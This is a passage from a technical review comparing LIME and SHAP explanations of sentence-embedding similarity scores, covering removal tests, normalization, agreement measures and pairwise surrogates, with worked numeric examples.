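Baniecki and colleagues instead change how often each mask occurs. They keep each token with probability p, so p = 0.7 favours texts that are mostly intact. Explanations fitted with p = 0.7 did better while the test removed the first half of the input, and those fitted with p = 0.3 did better on the second half. An explanation can therefore be the best available for lightly altered texts but not for nearly empty ones. Since KernelSHAP gives nearly empty texts far more weight than LIME does, the two methods may do well on different parts of the curve. Publishing the curves as well as the area under them would show any such difference, which the area alone would hide.

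The replacement token matters as much in the test as in the explanation. Suppose each removed word in the three-word text is replaced with the token from the earlier example, whose vector is (0.5, 0.5). The ranking stays the same, but with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ranking's AIPC per word falls from 0.40 to 0.09. Without the absolute values, it would rise from 0.48 to 0.59. The same change of token can therefore lower or raise the result depending on a small detail of the formula, even though the explanation is identical.

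Bluecher et al. (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, studied this problem on images with 40 ways of hiding parts of the input. When the test removed parts in only one order, either most important first or least important first, the ranking of explanation methods depended on how the parts were hidden. Combining the two orders produced consistent rankings. Randl and colleagues also use both orders, which makes their comparison of methods more trustworthy than a one-way test would be. However, they don't state which token the test uses for masking, so it isn't clear whether the test alters texts in the same way as LIME and KernelSHAP do in their own calculations. Running the test with two different replacement tokens would show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

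### Whether the test favours LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP calculate attributions by removing words, and the test evaluates those attributions by removing words too. One of the main criticisms of removal tests that Edin and colleagues list is that such a test resembles an attribution method, so it may reward methods for being similar to it. In the extreme case, one could search for the word-removal order that produces the steepest possible curve and present that order as the explanation. It would get the best possible score without offering any other evidence about the model.

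The retriever results don't suggest a strong bias towards masking methods. Integrated Gradients uses no masks, yet it did at least as well as LIME and KernelSHAP. It had the advantage of a tuned blank token, but the attention gradient needs no blank token and still slightly outscored LIME and KernelSHAP on DRAGON. On Arctic Embed 2, the attention gradient trailed them by 0.05.

The test's resemblance to LIME and SHAP matters less when the question is how the similarity would change without certain words, because that is what the test measures. LIME and SHAP can still fail it if they use too few masks or if the score depends heavily on combinations of words. The resemblance is a problem when someone uses the result to argue that masking methods describe the encoder better than gradient methods do. Using different replacements for the explanation and the test, such as the mask token for the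 explanation and plain deletion for the test, partly addresses this. A ranking that does well under both is less likely to depend on how the encoder treats one particular token.

### Comparing scores across encoders

LIME's scores of 0.49 on DRAGON and 0.69 on Arctic Embed 2 don't show that it is more faithful to Arctic Embed 2. Edin and colleagues show why with two linear models, each with four features and an output of 1. The feature weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In a linear model the weights are the correct attributions, so they explain both models perfectly.

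If we remove the features one at a time, starting with the most important, the average drop in output over the four steps is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1)/4 = 0.75 for the first model and (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.90 for the second. Starting with the least important, the averages are 0.50 and 0.35. The gap between the two orders is therefore 0.25 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies mainly on one feature.

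Edin and colleagues call the average drop the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They correct it with the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Both linear models then score 1. In the three-word example, the lowest possible average drop is 0.076 and the highest is 0.558. LIME and SHAP give the same ranking, which reaches the highest drop and so scores 1. Swapping words 2 and 3 in that ranking would lower the score to 0.51.

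These limits vary widely in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible value averaged about 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and 0.8 for another, so an uncorrected score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Randl and colleagues' rescaling corrects for differences in the range of scores, but not for how many words the encoder uses or how it combines them. They acknowledge that the highest achievable AIPC depends on the model.

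Normalization rarely changes which explanation method scores best on a given model. Edin and colleagues tested 12 classifiers and eight methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. On longer Yelp reviews, when words were removed starting with the least important, the rankings of methods before and after normalization had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the rankings of models. They consider normalization unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, although they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Normalization therefore gives no reason to doubt the tie between LIME and KernelSHAP on each retriever.

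The effect was larger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that models ignore most words in a long text, so most removals change nothing whichever model is tested, while a larger share of the words matters in a short text. Normalizing is therefore more important when comparing encoders on sentence pairs than on long passages.

The main objection is the amount of computation required. The exact version tries every order of removal, and 12 words can be removed in 479 million orders. A faster version keeps only the most promising orders at each step. With BERT on an A100 graphics processor, it took about a minute for a text of 100 features, and one dataset required 200 times as many candidate orders as the others. Short sentences can be solved exactly with less computation. The 479 million orders of a 12-word sentence pass through only 4,096 different masked texts, and the best order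 for a large set of words can be built from the best orders for smaller sets. A user who has scored every mask to get exact Shapley values can therefore find both limits without running the encoder again.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to test an explanation is to construct an input for which the right answer is known. Most of this work concerns classifiers. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) used both kinds of test on three detectors that classify documents as human-written or machine-written, and the results conflicted.

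The test with known answers uses hybrid texts made by joining random sentences from human and machine documents. If a detector calls a hybrid text machine-written, the token with the highest attribution should come from a machine-written sentence. The table shows how often each method's top token came from a sentence that matched the detector's label.

| Method | Trained on ChatGPT text | Trained on GPT-2 text | No task-specific training | Mean |
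|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |

SHAP clearly did best overall, and LIME did no better than chance. But LIME failed only on the two detectors with task-specific training. On the third, it scored within 0.004 of SHAP.

The removal test gave a different result. Schoenegger and colleagues removed up to 100 tokens from documents that the detectors had classified correctly. With fewer than ten tokens removed, accuracy fell slightly faster for LIME than for SHAP. At ten tokens, it had fallen by 46.9 percentage points for LIME, 50.4 for SHAP and 51.2 for randomly chosen tokens. Neither method beat random removal at ten tokens, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to the fact that words were missing. Schoenegger and colleagues had warned of this, because missing words may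 help reveal who wrote a text.

A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other because the two tests have different criteria. Attributions score well on the hybrid texts if they point to material typical of the predicted class. To score well on the removal test, they must rank words so that each further removal does as much damage as possible, whereas a Shapley value averages a word's effect over many combinations.

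The setup may also have favoured SHAP. It ran as PartitionSHAP, which groups neighbouring tokens, and in a hybrid text neighbouring tokens usually come from the same source. LIME did not group tokens. It also used only 1,000 masks on two of the detectors and 500 on the third, for documents of 50 to 150 words. Its explanations varied greatly between runs, with agreement averaging 0.136 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. LIME might have done better with its default 5,000 masks.

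A second test also favoured SHAP. Schoenegger and colleagues cut off the end of a document and had a language model write a new ending that changed the detector's decision. The new ending should then have higher attributions than the part the two versions share. It did in 77 percent of cases with SHAP, 59 percent with LIME and 50 percent with random values. Here too, the text to be identified was one continuous stretch, so grouping may have helped.

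In a study with 36 participants, one group saw LIME's explanations and another saw SHAP's. The LIME group rated its explanations as more useful, even though they were less accurate. That group predicted a detector's decisions correctly 74 percent of the time before seeing the explanations and 64 percent afterward. The SHAP group went from 76 to 78 percent, which was not a significant change. LIME showed only ten words per document and SHAP showed all of them, so presentation may explain part of the difference.

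High ratings for LIME in other studies need the same scrutiny. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) rates it highly on sentiment classifiers, using four measures: agreement with human annotations, stability under small changes to the text, consistency with the model's attention weights, and the contrast between explanations of different classes. None of these measures involves removing the words that LIME ranks highest to see whether the output changes.

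Baniecki and colleagues provide a newer test with known answers, and theirs uses cosine similarity. They combined four images into one, paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects shown, and checked whether an explanation connected each name to its own part of the picture. For the image-text model CLIP, Shapley values scored 0.70 with one object, 0.56 with two, 0.46 with three and 0.37 with four, where chance is 0.25. A related method that also assigns values to pairs of tokens stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. Part of the decline is built into the test, because a single number per token can't show which word belongs to which part of the picture. The result limits what a reader can learn from Shapley values when a text mentions several things, but it doesn't mean that they are wrong about each token's average effect.

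The hybrid design would be easy to adapt to sentence embeddings. Text B could consist of a paraphrase of A and an unrelated sentence, and the test would count how often the highest attribution falls in the paraphrase. Encoding the two sentences separately first would confirm that the paraphrase scores as more similar to A. The comparison should include both KernelSHAP and PartitionSHAP to show any advantage from grouping neighbouring words.

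## Where LIME and SHAP agree and where they differ

LIME and KernelSHAP get almost the same scores on removal tests, but these tests compare each method with the model and don't show whether the two explanations highlight the same words. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

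### Measures of agreement

The data scientists looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought the values were not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of the output. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns. The table applies them to the three-word example, where LIME gives 0.398, −0.182 and 0.130 and SHAP gives 0.569, −0.155 and 0.293. The top-k measures use k = 2.

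| Measure | What it counts | Words ranked by value | Words ranked by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k words that both lists contain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | the same, if the position also matches | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | the same as feature agreement, if the sign also matches | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, if position and sign both match | 1 | 0.5 |
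| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all word pairs in the same order | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | match between the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both methods order the signed values as word 1, word 3, word 2, and all three signs match. But by absolute size, word 2 ranks second in LIME and word 3 ranks second in SHAP. Krishna and colleagues use absolute size for their top-k lists, which suits a reader looking for any influential word. Someone who wants to know which words raise a similarity score should rank by signed value, and anyone publishing an agreement figure should state which ranking they used.

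None of these measures shows how much the values differ in size. SHAP gives word 3 more than twice as much as LIME does, and its values add up to 0.707, compared with 0.346 for LIME. Pearson correlation is 0.996 even though it compares the values directly, because it is unaffected by differences in scale or offset. The mean absolute difference, 0.12 per word, does reflect the gap.

Overlap also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random rankings of n words share k/n of their top k on average, so two random top-ten lists for a 12-word sentence have an expected overlap of 0.83. Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists of 20 words with ten in common have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 0.33.

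### When the two methods must agree

Suppose the masked score is a constant plus a fixed amount for each word present:

v(S) = c + the sum of aᵢ over the words in S.

When the score is additive, adding word i changes it by aᵢ whichever words are already there, so the word's SHAP value, the average change over all orders, is also aᵢ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) states this as a lemma for linear models. LIME's surrogate can reproduce every masked score exactly by setting βᵢ = aᵢ, so the weights LIME gives the masked texts make no difference. Both methods therefore return the same numbers, apart from shrinkage from LIME's ridge penalty and any error from using too few masks. In the three-word example, the raw dot product is additive, and both methods give the words 1, 0 and 1.

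The guarantee depends on both methods treating a word as either present or absent. On tabular data, they can differ even when the model is linear. LIME's coefficients are then a scaled version of the model's gradient, as Gaudel and colleagues note, while SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its mean. A below-average feature with a positive weight can therefore get a positive coefficient from LIME and a negative value from SHAP. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) gives an example where the two methods disagree on the sign of all three features. LIME gives −0.16, 0.41 and −0.03, while SHAP gives 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24. The paper suggests that interactions between the features may be the cause, but the difference in what the numbers mean could also contribute. Sign disagreements on tabular data are therefore a poor guide to whether the methods will disagree on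 text.

Now let both texts be masked, and let the score be a sum of word-pair products:

v(S, T) = the sum of mᵢⱼ over the words i in S and j in T,

where S and T are the words kept in A and B, and mᵢⱼ is the dot product of the vectors of word i and word j. If A stays fixed, this is just the additive case, and word j gets the whole of every product it belongs to. If both texts are masked, mᵢⱼ counts only when both words are present. Word i returns before word j in half of all orders, and the product then arrives with j. In the other half it arrives with i. Each word's Shapley value is therefore half the sum of its products.

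A linear fit can give the same answer. Write zᵢ and zⱼ for the two mask entries, and suppose the masks keep each word independently with probability p. Then

zᵢzⱼ = p zᵢ + p zⱼ − p² + (zᵢ − p)(zⱼ − p).

The last term is uncorrelated with the presence of any single word, so a linear model cannot capture any of it. The best linear fit gives each of the two words a coefficient of p·mᵢⱼ. If every mask counts equally, p is ½ and the coefficients equal the Shapley values, even though no word in this model has an effect without a partner in the other text.

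LIME gives more weight to masks that leave the texts nearly complete, which has much the same effect as raising p. As p approaches 1, each word's share of the product mᵢⱼ approaches the whole of mᵢⱼ. This is the effect of deleting that word from the full text, because the product disappears when either word is deleted. The deletion effects of all the words in both texts add up to twice the score, since every product counts once for each of its two words.

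At its default settings, LIME gives each word between half and all of each of its products. For two ten-word sentences masked together, with no repeated words, the share is about 0.65. The LIME coefficients then add up to about 1.27 times the score, while the Shapley values add up to exactly the score. Both methods rank the words in the same order.

### How the cosine and the context separate them

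Cosine similarity divides by the length of the text's vector, which depends on all the remaining words together. In the three-word example, words 1 and 3 score 1 and 0.707 on their own but only 0.894 as a pair, so their joint effect is 0.894 − 1 − 0.707 = −0.813. The same calculation gives −0.293 for words 1 and 2 and −0.260 for words 2 and 3. Subtracting all the single-word and pair effects from the full score leaves +0.365, which is the further effect of the three words together.

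With the score broken up in this way, it is possible to trace where word 1 gets its two different attributions.

| Part of the score | Size | SHAP credits to word 1 | LIME credits to word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effects of words 1 and 2 and of words 1 and 3 | −1.106 | −0.553 | −0.648 |
| Joint effect of words 2 and 3 | −0.260 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Joint effect of all three | 0.365 | 0.122 | 0 |
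| Total | | 0.569 | 0.398 |

SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the words involved. In a three-word text, LIME gives each word in a pair 0.586 of the pair's joint effect and the third word −0.175 of it. LIME's scores leave out the joint effect of all three words, because that effect appears only in the full text, which is one of the 5,000 rows.

LIME's coefficients are closer than SHAP's values to the effect of deleting a single word. Deleting word 1, 2 or 3 on its own lowers the score by 0.260, −0.187 and 0 respectively (the negative figure means the score rises), and each word's LIME coefficient lies between that figure and its SHAP value.

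Weighting all masks equally would bring LIME much closer to SHAP, with coefficients of 0.539, −0.185 and 0.262, each still 0.030 below the SHAP value. Both methods would then split the joint effect of two words in the same way. For a joint effect of three words, LIME would give each word a quarter of the effect, while SHAP gives each a third. For four words, the shares would be an eighth with LIME and a quarter with SHAP.

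LIME and SHAP disagree in this example only because the score is divided by length. They give identical results for the raw dot product. A transformer adds another source of disagreement, because the products mᵢⱼ change with the context. Suppose A is about lending and B contains "bank" and "loan". The vector for "bank" is probably closer to A when "loan" is also present. SHAP assigns half of this joint effect to "bank", because "loan" is added back before "bank" in half of the orders. LIME assigns more than half to "bank", because most of the texts with significant weight still contain "loan". If a word's meaning depends on a longer phrase, the two methods can differ by a larger factor.

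*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested explanation methods on synthetic models whose correct attributions were known. Every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors, while LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the models at all. The models weren't encoders, and the errors were measured against the correct attributions, not between methods. Still, two methods that are both exact on a model without interactions can disagree more as their errors grow.

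### Differences that come from the settings

Comparisons of LIME and SHAP often change several other things along with the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see. Three of these choices apply here: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the attribution is measured against, and how the method chooses and weights the altered inputs. A user can make the first two the same for LIME and KernelSHAP, and only the third is an essential difference between them.

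How words are removed shows how much this can matter. LIME deletes words by default, while SHAP's text masker replaces them with a token. The table shows the three-word example both ways, using the same replacement token (0.5, 0.5) as before.

| Method and treatment | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deletion | 0.398 | −0.182 | 0.130 |
| SHAP, deletion | 0.569 | −0.155 | 0.293 |
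| LIME, replacement | 0.196 | −0.171 | 0.005 |
| SHAP, replacement | 0.195 | −0.200 | 0.005 |

LIME and SHAP differ by at most 0.03 when both use replacement. Switching SHAP from deletion to replacement changes each word's score by 0.24 on average, about twice the gap between LIME and SHAP when both use deletion. A user who left both packages at their defaults would compare the first row with the last and might attribute the difference to the method, though it comes mostly from the choice between deletion and replacement. The methods agree under replacement because this token keeps the vector's length fairly steady, so no joint effect is larger than 0.07. Another token might not keep the length as steady.

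*LIME-LLM* (2026) illustrates the effect on real classifiers. It keeps LIME's general approach but has a language model write fluent altered texts instead of leaving gaps. Its ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the words are ranked, was 34 percent higher than standard LIME's on film-review sentences (SST-2) and 135 percent higher on sentences labelled for grammaticality (CoLA).

LIME can treat a word as one item while SHAP splits it into three tokens, which affects both the ranking and any top-k overlap. Giving both methods the same list of words solves this. Adding up the tokens' SHAP values afterwards doesn't fully solve it.

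Results labelled SHAP values may be Owen values, so a comparison of LIME with Shapley values should use KernelSHAP or an exact calculation.

When LIME uses too few samples, its explanations vary from run to run, which limits how closely they can agree with SHAP's. Comparing a single unstable LIME run with a SHAP explanation therefore reveals little about how the methods differ.

LIME returns ten words by default, while SHAP returns a value for every token. Choosing which words to highlight requires a cutoff on these values, and the same cutoff can be strict for one method and lenient for the other. Changing LIME's kernel width can also reorder its ranking of the features, as Gaudel and colleagues found on one tabular dataset.

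To separate these causes from a real disagreement, a user can first run each method several times with different random seeds. The agreement between runs of one method limits how well it can agree with another. If two LIME runs correlate at 0.7 and two KernelSHAP runs at 0.9, noise alone limits the expected correlation between the methods to about √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79. A measured correlation of 0.75 would then be close to that limit.

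The next step is to use the same words, way of removing them, fixed text and empty text for both methods. For a short text, computing both explanations from one complete table of masked scores also removes sampling error, so any remaining difference comes from how the methods weigh the same scores. Running PartitionSHAP on the same table shows how much its grouping of words adds to the difference. For longer texts, using one set of sampled masks for both methods helps in a similar way, although the regressions still have some noise.

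A sign mismatch between two methods means little when a word's score is close to zero, such as 0.002. Rahulamathavan and colleagues compared SHAP with PLEX, the small network they trained to predict attributions, on a classifier for signs of depression. The two methods gave the same sign to more than 75 percent of all words, 91 percent of words with an absolute score of at least 0.01, and 98 percent of those at 0.05 or above. The comparison didn't include LIME, but near-zero values can easily change sign under any method.

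### The same sentence pairs under both methods

Lozano and colleagues print the output of both LIME and SHAP for three sentence pairs, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two on sentence embeddings. The values measure dissimilarity, and each method marks a word in the second sentence if that word's value is above the threshold. Both methods used the same encoder for each pair.

| Second sentence | Differs from the first in | LIME marks | SHAP marks |
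|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Civil War, hurricanes destroyed the plantation house. | "Before" instead of "Following", and word order | "Before the", "War", "plantation house." (threshold 0.030) | the comma and the full stop (0.010) |
| Enterprise version supports RAM disk size between 1GiB to 128GiB. | "Enterprise" instead of "Retail", and both sizes | nothing (0.015) | "Enterprise", "to" (0.030) |
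| China stock index futures close lower - Jan. 24 | "lower" instead of "higher", and the date | "stock index", "close lower", "Jan", "24" (0.010) | "stock", "- Jan. 24" (0.005) |

On the Civil War pair, LIME and SHAP have no words in common and share only the final full stop, which is part of LIME's last span. Different units may explain part of this disagreement, because LIME's code can't give a comma its own value at its default settings.

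The thresholds differ in every row, so these marks don't show how either method ranked the words. SHAP may have ranked "Before" just below the comma. But the thresholds do put bounds on the values. LIME gave "Before" more than 0.030 and SHAP gave it no more than 0.010, so SHAP would have left the word unmarked at LIME's threshold too. On the second pair, SHAP gave the higher value, scoring "Enterprise" above 0.030 while LIME gave it at most 0.015. On the third, LIME gave "lower" more than 0.010 and SHAP gave it at most 0.005.

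The methods therefore produced different values, though not necessarily because they weigh the masked texts differently. SHAP masked both sentences and probably used PartitionSHAP with a replacement token, while LIME normally deletes words. There is also no simple conversion between the two scales. For their best runs on the main dataset, Lozano and colleagues list thresholds of 0.030 for LIME and 0.010 for SHAP with the smaller encoder, but 0.001 for LIME and 0.030 for SHAP with the larger one.

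Three examples are too few to show how often LIME and SHAP disagree. The experiments covered more than 1,100 pairs, and comparing the two methods' token values on all of them would give this rate, which is missing from the literature. If the values were saved, the comparison wouldn't require running either method again.

### Measured agreement on rankers and classifiers

The nearest substitute for such a rate comes from research on search. *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (Fernando, Singh and Anand, 2019) compared LIME with DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a network's internal activations. The study explained the top three documents for each of 50 difficult queries, using three neural rankers. These rankers match the words of a query and a document directly, so they aren't sentence-embedding models.

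DeepSHAP compares a document with a reference document, which plays the same role as SHAP's fully masked text. Fernando and colleagues tried five kinds of reference, including unknown-word tokens, common words and a random document. They counted how many of LIME's top words were among DeepSHAP's top 50, ignoring signs. The ranges below cover the five references.

| Ranker | LIME's top 10 found | LIME's top 30 found |
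|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 64–89% | 58–67% |
| MatchPyramid | 76–80% | 55–57% |
| PACRR-DRMM | 58–64% | 30–37% |

This is a lenient test, because each of LIME's ten words can appear anywhere in DeepSHAP's list of 50. For PACRR-DRMM, extending that list to 100 words recovered none of the missing words. Yet LIME's linear model fitted this ranker best, with 99 percent accuracy on altered documents that weren't used to fit it, so a poor fit probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

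The choice of reference document seems a more likely cause of the disagreement. When Fernando and colleagues changed only the reference, DeepSHAP's word lists usually overlapped by less than 50 percent. One query, "cult lifestyles", returned an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. LIME's ten words and DeepSHAP's had six in common when DeepSHAP used one reference, but only one, "cult", when it used another. Such results reflect the choice of reference as much as the difference between LIME and SHAP. Unlike KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP also uses the network's internals and doesn't mask words.

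Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, LIME and four gradient methods on a classifier that sorts news sentences by topic using an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of these words had the same rank in both lists. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

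On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and the same top regions 95 percent of the time. The features scored were large regions from segmentation maps rather than single words. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. They used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so noise probably isn't the main reason for the low agreement on text. The closer agreement on photographs suggests that LIME and SHAP may agree better on phrases or whole sentences than on single words, but nobody in these studies tested this on an encoder.

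LIME and SHAP seem to agree more in recent results on text classifiers. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.8 between their word scores and concludes that the methods focus on similar words. But a few very influential words can produce most of such a correlation, even if the methods rank the rest differently. *CALM* (2026) finds a high overlap between the methods' 50 most influential words, such as "terrorist" and "sexist", in a test set about stereotypes. It averages each word's influence over the whole set, so if LIME credits a word too much in one text and too little in the next, the average hides both errors.

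LIME and SHAP can also select mostly the same features but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which studies credit risk using tabular data, the two methods share eight of their ten most important features overall. But the rank correlation on those eight is only 0.52, not significantly different from zero, and only one feature is in both top threes. LIME's top feature is eleventh in SHAP's list, which someone looking for the single most important feature couldn't tell from the 80 percent overlap.

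*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods, including LIME and SHAP. Agreement was high for well-defined diagnoses, where the classifier was accurate, and much lower for a vague general category where it often failed. When a few terms decide the classification, all the methods can easily identify them. If the same holds for similarity scores, the methods should agree most on pairs whose score depends on a few shared keywords, and least on near-paraphrases where many words have small effects. This is a guess, because a single similarity score has no exact counterpart to a classifier's accuracy.

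### Equal faithfulness with different rankings

Two methods that rank the words of every text identically must get the same result on a removal test, but methods can also get the same result with different rankings, even on a single text. Suppose a score is the sum of four words worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One ranking swaps the top two words and another swaps the bottom two. The area between the removal curves is 0.8 for both rankings, compared with 1.0 for the correct order. Yet the two rankings put different words first, and their rank correlation is 0.6.

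The near-tie that Randl and colleagues found on two retrievers doesn't show that LIME and SHAP agree closely, because averages over many passages can hide further differences. They don't report a correlation between the two methods' attributions.

### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Attributions on which LIME and KernelSHAP agree are arguably trustworthy. The two methods weight the masked texts very differently, so if they still return similar numbers, the attributions don't depend much on the weighting. One common reason for agreement would be that the words affect the similarity score almost independently, in which case a single number per word is a good summary.

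LIME and SHAP can agree even when words don't contribute independently to the score. When the score is a sum of word-pair products, an evenly weighted linear fit matches the Shapley values exactly, although each product depends on two words. Comparing the attributions with deletion effects would reveal this dependence, because deleting a word changes the score by twice its attribution.

A greater concern is that both methods depend on the same masked scores. In the three-word example, they agree best when a token replaces the removed words, which hides word 3's effect from both methods equally. If two explanations share an unsuitable token, a missing task prefix or a badly chosen unit, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A more convincing check is to also change how removed words are treated and see whether the attributions hold up.

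Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding agreement to the training objective, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. If this training makes the model respond to its features more independently, the explanations may also become more accurate. But high agreement after this training can't serve as an independent test of the explanations, because the model was trained to produce it.

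Disagreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions the user prefers. This is true of LIME and SHAP when both have enough masks and identical settings, but an estimate can still be far from its own target. For example, a KernelSHAP run with too few masks gives a poor estimate of the Shapley values.

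Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP over LIME in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They asked people to divide the credit in simple stories, for example among three men whose winnings depended on the highest score any of them achieved. The answers matched SHAP much better than LIME. This suggests that people find SHAP's way of sharing credit natural, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how deleting a word would change the similarity score.

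In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of responses showed that practitioners settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. For a similarity score, the user can choose the method based on what they want to know. SHAP suits a user who needs the word contributions to add up to the difference between the score and a stated starting score. LIME is usually closer to the effect of small edits, but a user interested in one particular edit is better off encoding the edited text and computing the new score. If the two methods still disagree about a word after all the settings match, the word's effect depends on which other words are present, and scoring it together with those words will be more informative than choosing between the two numbers.

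## What one score per word leaves out: explanations by word pairs

A word's effect on a similarity score depends partly on the words in the other text. The score is calculated by multiplying the two texts' vectors, so neither text contributes anything alone. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can only divide the score among the parts of one input or the other. For example, "kitten" may get a high value, but a list of single values doesn't show whether it matched "cat", "garden" or a little of both.

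The three-word example makes the loss concrete. Suppose that text A, whose vector is (1, 0), consists of two words with the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The raw dot product of A and B then splits into six products:

| | Word 1 of B | Word 2 of B | Word 3 of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second word of A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

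With A fixed, LIME and SHAP both return the bottom row. Word 2 gets zero because it matches the first word of A as strongly as it clashes with the second. A word with no connection to A would also get zero.

The bottom row is still correct, though, and it is often all the user wants to know, for example when they are looking for the sentence that made a document rank highly. It is also easier to read, since two ten-word sentences have 100 word pairs between them.

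Scores for single words are not enough when the user needs to know whether a match makes sense. In one image-caption pair from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link is between the word "doll" and a part of the picture showing the word "dollar". A single-word score would mark "doll" as important, which looks reasonable, but would not show the link to "dollar".

### A distance fitted to masked pairs

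Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues keep most of LIME's procedure but change the surrogate. They mask both sentences, record the cosine distance for each masked pair, and fit the formula

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ W (x − y).

Here x and y are lists of zeros and ones that record which words each sentence contains, and W is a matrix with a row and a column for every word in the pair. Written out, d is the sum of (xⱼ − yⱼ) Wⱼₖ (xₖ − yₖ) over all j and k. A word that occurs in both sentences has a difference of 0 and drops out. As in LIME, masked pairs closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The fit requires W to be positive semidefinite, so no predicted distance can be negative.

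The encoder gives "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" a distance of 0.38. Only "harp" and "keyboard" differ, so the formula reduces to

d = W(harp, harp) + W(keyboard, keyboard) − 2 W(harp, keyboard).

The first two terms are the distance each word adds by appearing in only one of the sentences. The third, which LIME lacks, reduces the distance when one word replaces the other. With made-up values of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.12, the distance would be 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.38. In the fitted matrix, the third term also partly offsets the other two, presumably because both words name musical instruments.

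The formula also accounts for "playing". Removing the word from both sentences makes the difference zero again, which two separate LIME coefficients could not describe.

A longer pair has one question about what "you want to do next" and another about what "you're going to do". The word "next" adds little to the distance, because its pairings with "going" and "guess" offset most of its own contribution. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that "next" and "going" both refer to the future.

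This surrogate explains only the differences between the sentences. Words that both sentences share get zero on the original pair, even if they account for most of the similarity. Since x and y don't represent word order, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have a fitted distance of exactly 0, even if the encoder gives them different embeddings.

A simpler version keeps only the diagonal of W, which leaves one penalty per differing word and no reduction for substitutions. Fitting its explanations for the sentence pairs took 35 seconds on 25 processor cores, compared with 43 seconds for the full matrix.

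### Applying an explanation to a neighbouring pair

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested these surrogates on the STS benchmark, a collection of 8,628 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model from Google. For each of the 1,379 test pairs, they predicted the distance using the explanation fitted to the nearest other test pair. They call the mean absolute error of these predictions generalized infidelity. The table also gives the error when each explanation is used to predict its own pair's distance.

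| Surrogate | Error on its own pair | Error on the neighbouring pair | Correlation on the neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the joined texts | 0.169 | 0.462 | 0.042 |
| Joint Search LIME | 0.000 | 0.321 | 0.063 |
| Diagonal W | 0.077 | 0.257 | 0.333 |
| Full W | 0.001 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

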